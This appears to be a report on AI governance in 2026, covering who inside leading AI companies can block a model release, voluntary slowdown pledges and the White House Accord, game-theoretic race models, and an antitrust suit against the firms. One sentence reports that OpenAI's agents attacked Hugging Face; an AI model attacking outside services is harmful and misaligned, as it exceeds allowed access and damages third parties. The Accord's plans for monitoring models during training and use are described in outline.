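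The government has pushed for both more and less caution. In June it ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 because of a safety concern, during a dispute in which it wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on Claude.

### How many people could stop a release

A chief executive can always decide not to release a model, but the harder case is when they want to release one that others think is unsafe. The table lists the main people inside each company who could stop that release under the known rules.

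| Developer | Who could stop the chief executive | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A majority of the foundation's safety committee, or the company's board | The old board dismissed the chief executive, who returned in four days |
| Anthropic | Four of seven directors, if every seat is filled; a majority of trustees could replace the trust's directors | The trust has appointed directors |
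| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive or board, which Page and Brin can replace | Google refused DeepMind more legal independence |
| Meta | In practice nobody, if Zuckerberg insists | He has kept control since the 2012 listing |
| SpaceXAI | In practice nobody, if Musk insists | The company dropped its public-benefit status |

These counts leave out employees, who may be the strongest check on a company if they can easily find jobs elsewhere. If several hundred engineers refused to help with a release, they could probably stop it. But OpenAI's staff used their power to restore a chief executive, and employees who own shares may prefer an early release.

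A committee's veto is also worth much less if its members hesitate to use it. In the earlier worked example, an independent second judge who always acts cuts the chance of a harmful release from 16% to 3%. Let q be the chance that the committee acts when it believes the chief executive is wrong. The chance of a harmful release is then

0.16 × (1 − 0.84q)

The chance is 9% if the committee acts half the time and 15% if it acts one time in ten. After what happened to OpenAI's directors in 2023, a committee member might well hesitate to act. Meta and SpaceXAI have no such committee, so the chance stays at 16% unless the person in charge asks for independent advice and follows it.

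## Whether a few firms can agree to slow down

If only a handful of people decide how fast the leading developers move, they might be able to agree to slow down together. In 2026 several of them said they wanted to. By the end of September the five developers with the most compute had all signed the same page of safety commitments, which is some evidence that a small group can coordinate. However, they only agreed to check their models and made no commitment to build them more slowly.

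### What each party promised

In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a non-binding open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they admitted to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Fudenberg and Koh count more than 1,300 computer scientists among the signatories and describe a more modest request, for help developing the tools a slowdown would need.

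In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI systems had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposes that every frontier developer let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with China. Of these measures, Anthropic committed itself only to letting in outside evaluators.

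Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed about the pace and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Unlike Amodei's plan, this would slow releases while the companies kept racing internally, where rivals can't see how far ahead anyone is.

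WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* doesn't include Mark Zuckerberg in its list of executives who support a slowdown. He did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with the heads of Google, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In his public comment on the accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, he praises its controls and audits but doesn't mention speed.

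Under the Accord, each company promises internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord requires no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The board committee will also be a weaker check at Meta and SpaceX than at OpenAI, because Zuckerberg and Musk can replace the directors who sit on it.

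| | Who made a commitment | To do what | What outsiders can check | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, July | Nobody | The signatories asked the government to act | Who signed | None |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Admit outside evaluators | Whether evaluators have started work, and anything they publish | None |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Set up controls, audits and board oversight | Little, since companies need not publish the audits | None |
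| Amodei's second essay, 30 November | Anthropic | Delay one training run, and wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next | Almost nothing | None |

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign. Their companies rent chips to several developers, so their signatures could have made an agreement much easier to enforce.

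### What happened next

The companies have since done some of what they promised. Amodei says that evaluators have begun work inside Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that the company is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. An evaluator would find it hard to offend a client that pays it $200 million a year, since New York's garages became lenient over much smaller sums.

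Companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, according to Tech Trenches. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). None of these releases broke the Accord, which lets a company release models as quickly as it likes if it has the promised controls.

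In his second essay, Amodei asked Congress to require a developer that had trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and to let an agency extend the wait. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps to build its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, but it decides for itself which research counts as safety work and so is exempt. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists Amodei's other proposals, which include compulsory risk assessments before training, internal use and release, and a power for the authorities to stop training that fails a safety standard.

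### Why an audit doesn't slow a race

In the racing model described earlier, Gan finds that the Accord would not slow the developers down. Each still chooses how much of its compute to use for making models more capable, and gains as much as before from getting ahead.

Audits could make safety research more productive, but developers would speed up in response, as they do when a rule makes them spend more on safety. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept to their old speed, but only to 66% if they sped up. Making the Accord's four parts compulsory wouldn't change this, because each developer would still choose its own speed.

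Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work. The Accord could delay particular models, but only when an auditor finds a problem and the company takes it seriously, for example by spending three months fixing a dangerous model.

Gan's equations show a different weakness in voluntary promises about speed. The table shows what happens when one, two or all three developers slow to the pace best for them jointly, while any others choose their own speed. A company's expected value is 100 when all three slow down. Gan reports the catastrophe figures for zero, one and three developers slowing down. The other figures are approximate solutions of the same equations.

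| Developers that slow down | Value of each one that slows | Value of each one that doesn't | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 | 75% |
| One | 24 | 64 | 57% |
| Two | 53 | 172 | 17% |
| All three | 100 | – | 6% |

Every company would rather have all three slow down than none. But whatever the other two do, a company does better by not slowing. It gets 30 instead of 24 if neither of the others slows, 64 instead of 53 if one does, and 172 instead of 100 if both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. To keep the third company in the agreement, a penalty would have to be at least 72, or nearly three-quarters of what the company expects to be worth under the agreement. New York's maximum fine of $3 million is far smaller.

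The table also shows that two of the three companies could achieve most of the safety benefit if they actually held back. With both rivals far behind, the third could win without hurrying and would cut its capability research to about 4% of its compute, but each company would want to be the third.

These numbers depend on Gan's assumed inputs and fixed speeds. If the companies could react to each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of going back to 30 might be a sufficient penalty. Evaluators inside each company could make this possible. Amodei sees them as the key to verifying any promise about pace, but they would need permission to tell someone outside the company how fast it was training.

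### The antitrust problem

A joint promise to slow down might also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or cut output almost automatically. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to train models more slowly, their customers would get less progress for the same subscription, which looks a lot like a cut in output.

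An agreement to slow down is hard to defend in court on safety grounds. An American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, because a defendant can't justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The argument for pacing AI is close to the one the court rejected. There is also some basis for suspecting that such agreements harm the public. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting it. If the accusation was right, their joint slowdown made the public less safe.

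Some steps carry much less antitrust risk than an agreement to slow down. A company can slow down on its own, and companies can jointly ask the government for rules. They can also usually share accident reports, testing methods and ways to protect model weights, provided they don't use the meetings to discuss prices or release dates. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which qualifying joint research and standard-setting are judged under the rule of reason. The Accord's meetings on standards are closer to these activities than to an agreement to slow down, although Gan notes that even they may raise antitrust concerns.

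Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman answered that the companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin. Both could be right, because discussing dangers is different from agreeing on how fast to develop AI. A waiver for conversations might not protect an agreement to limit training. A Justice Department promise not to prosecute might not either, because customers could still sue the companies for three times their losses. To protect such an agreement properly, Congress would have to specify which limits were allowed and block private lawsuits over them. If Congress set the limits itself, the companies could obey them without an exemption.

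On 18 September, within a week of the first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the subscribers live in Florida and California and accuse the companies of publicly agreeing to restrain competition. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their evidence includes the July letter and the executives' replies on 12 September. Huamani reports that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, and ETV Bharat adds that they don't object to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. The four companies had not responded to the allegations by 19 September, and the coverage predates any ruling.

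The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives praising an essay may not be enough. None of the executives named a speed, a date or a model they would hold back. Musk said research would probably continue as before, and Anthropic and Google went on to release new models. These facts should help the companies in court, but they also suggest that the companies hadn't really agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs would have a much better case if the companies had agreed on something specific enough to reduce the danger. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, mentions another lawsuit, which seeks to stop largely the same companies from developing AI at all.

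### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Smaller developers think a freeze would leave them permanently behind. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which builds open models with money from the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that his institute's model was about six months behind the best. He said that in a freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said a privately coordinated slowdown would preserve the advantage of the few laboratories with the most compute, money and customers. WKAR reported that Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that when leading companies lock up a market, their smaller rivals can only sell themselves or close.

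A limit need not apply to developers behind the frontier, which is a good reply to part of this objection. A developer six months behind, like Bellamy's, can serve as an example, with progress measured in months of work at normal speed.

| Rule | Gap after one year | When the follower reaches the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6 months | After 6 months |
| Everyone stops | 6 months | Never, while the rule lasts |
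| Everyone works at half speed | 6 months | After 12 months |
| Only the leader works at half speed | None | After 6 months |

Bellamy is right about a freeze, and a rule that slowed everyone equally would hurt his institute too. A rule that slowed only the leader would let the institute catch up within a year. Amodei's waiting period is closer to a rule that slows only the leader, since it would apply to models much more capable than earlier ones. But he wants his rules to cover companies near the frontier as well as those at it, so a follower would need to know what "near" means.

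The reply works less well for Frosst's complaint. A follower with an equally good model would still have fewer customers and fewer chips. The leaders could also strengthen their position during the slowdown by using compute freed from research to serve more people. A fair limit on speed wouldn't remove those advantages, but Congress could address them separately, for example by requiring cloud companies to rent chips to all developers on similar terms.

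Letting followers catch up is also risky, because in the economic models a race is most dangerous when the competitors are close together. A rule that slows only the leader brings them closer. If the rule lapsed after a year, there might be six developers at the frontier instead of three, all free to race. So a limit that doesn't protect the leaders has to last, or another rule has to replace it.

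Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. It is reasonable to suspect self-interest, but we can't judge from that suspicion whether the proposal is good. In Gan's model, a common limit more than triples each leading company's expected value, mainly because the company is much more likely to survive. The leaders would therefore want a limit both if they were protecting their market and if the danger were real.

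The French entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, worries instead about the officials who could halt an AI company. He says Amodei writes at length about making AI safe but says nothing about controlling the regulator. This is a serious objection to giving an agency open-ended powers, but a weaker one to a fixed waiting period, which leaves officials fewer decisions to make.

### Who would have to join

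President Trump has opposed anything that would slow the AI industry. In May he cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing new models because he didn't want to hinder America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). In September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the Accord's terms as letting the companies press ahead and police themselves, which suited him. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump could veto a law to slow AI development, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to pass it.

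Chinese developers have not signed any agreement to slow down, and Amodei's plan makes it harder for them to do so because it would slow American companies while keeping restrictions on the chips that China can buy. The state-run *China Daily* compared the plan to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that another state newspaper, the *Global Times*, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, would instead negotiate with China to freeze new models until both governments were sure that people could keep control of them. Amodei thinks any agreement with China must either make undetected cheating impossible or be so limited that cheating wouldn't threaten anyone's military security.

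An agreement to delay has to include everyone who could reach the frontier before the delay ends, so a longer delay needs more parties. For six weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are probably enough, since nobody else has held the lead. For four months or more, the agreement would also need Meta, SpaceXAI and the developers of the best open-weight models, such as Moonshot and Alibaba. The open-weight developers matter most, because nobody can withdraw their models if they publish first. At the 90% reliability assumed earlier, the chance that everyone complies drops from 73% with three parties to 48% with these seven.

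A delay of a year would also need the cooperation of the Chinese and American governments, because American companies can't inspect data centres in China. Amodei estimates that it would use up the entire American lead. Yet in Gan's model, even the best common rule that delays progress by no more than 12 months leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. So far the two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
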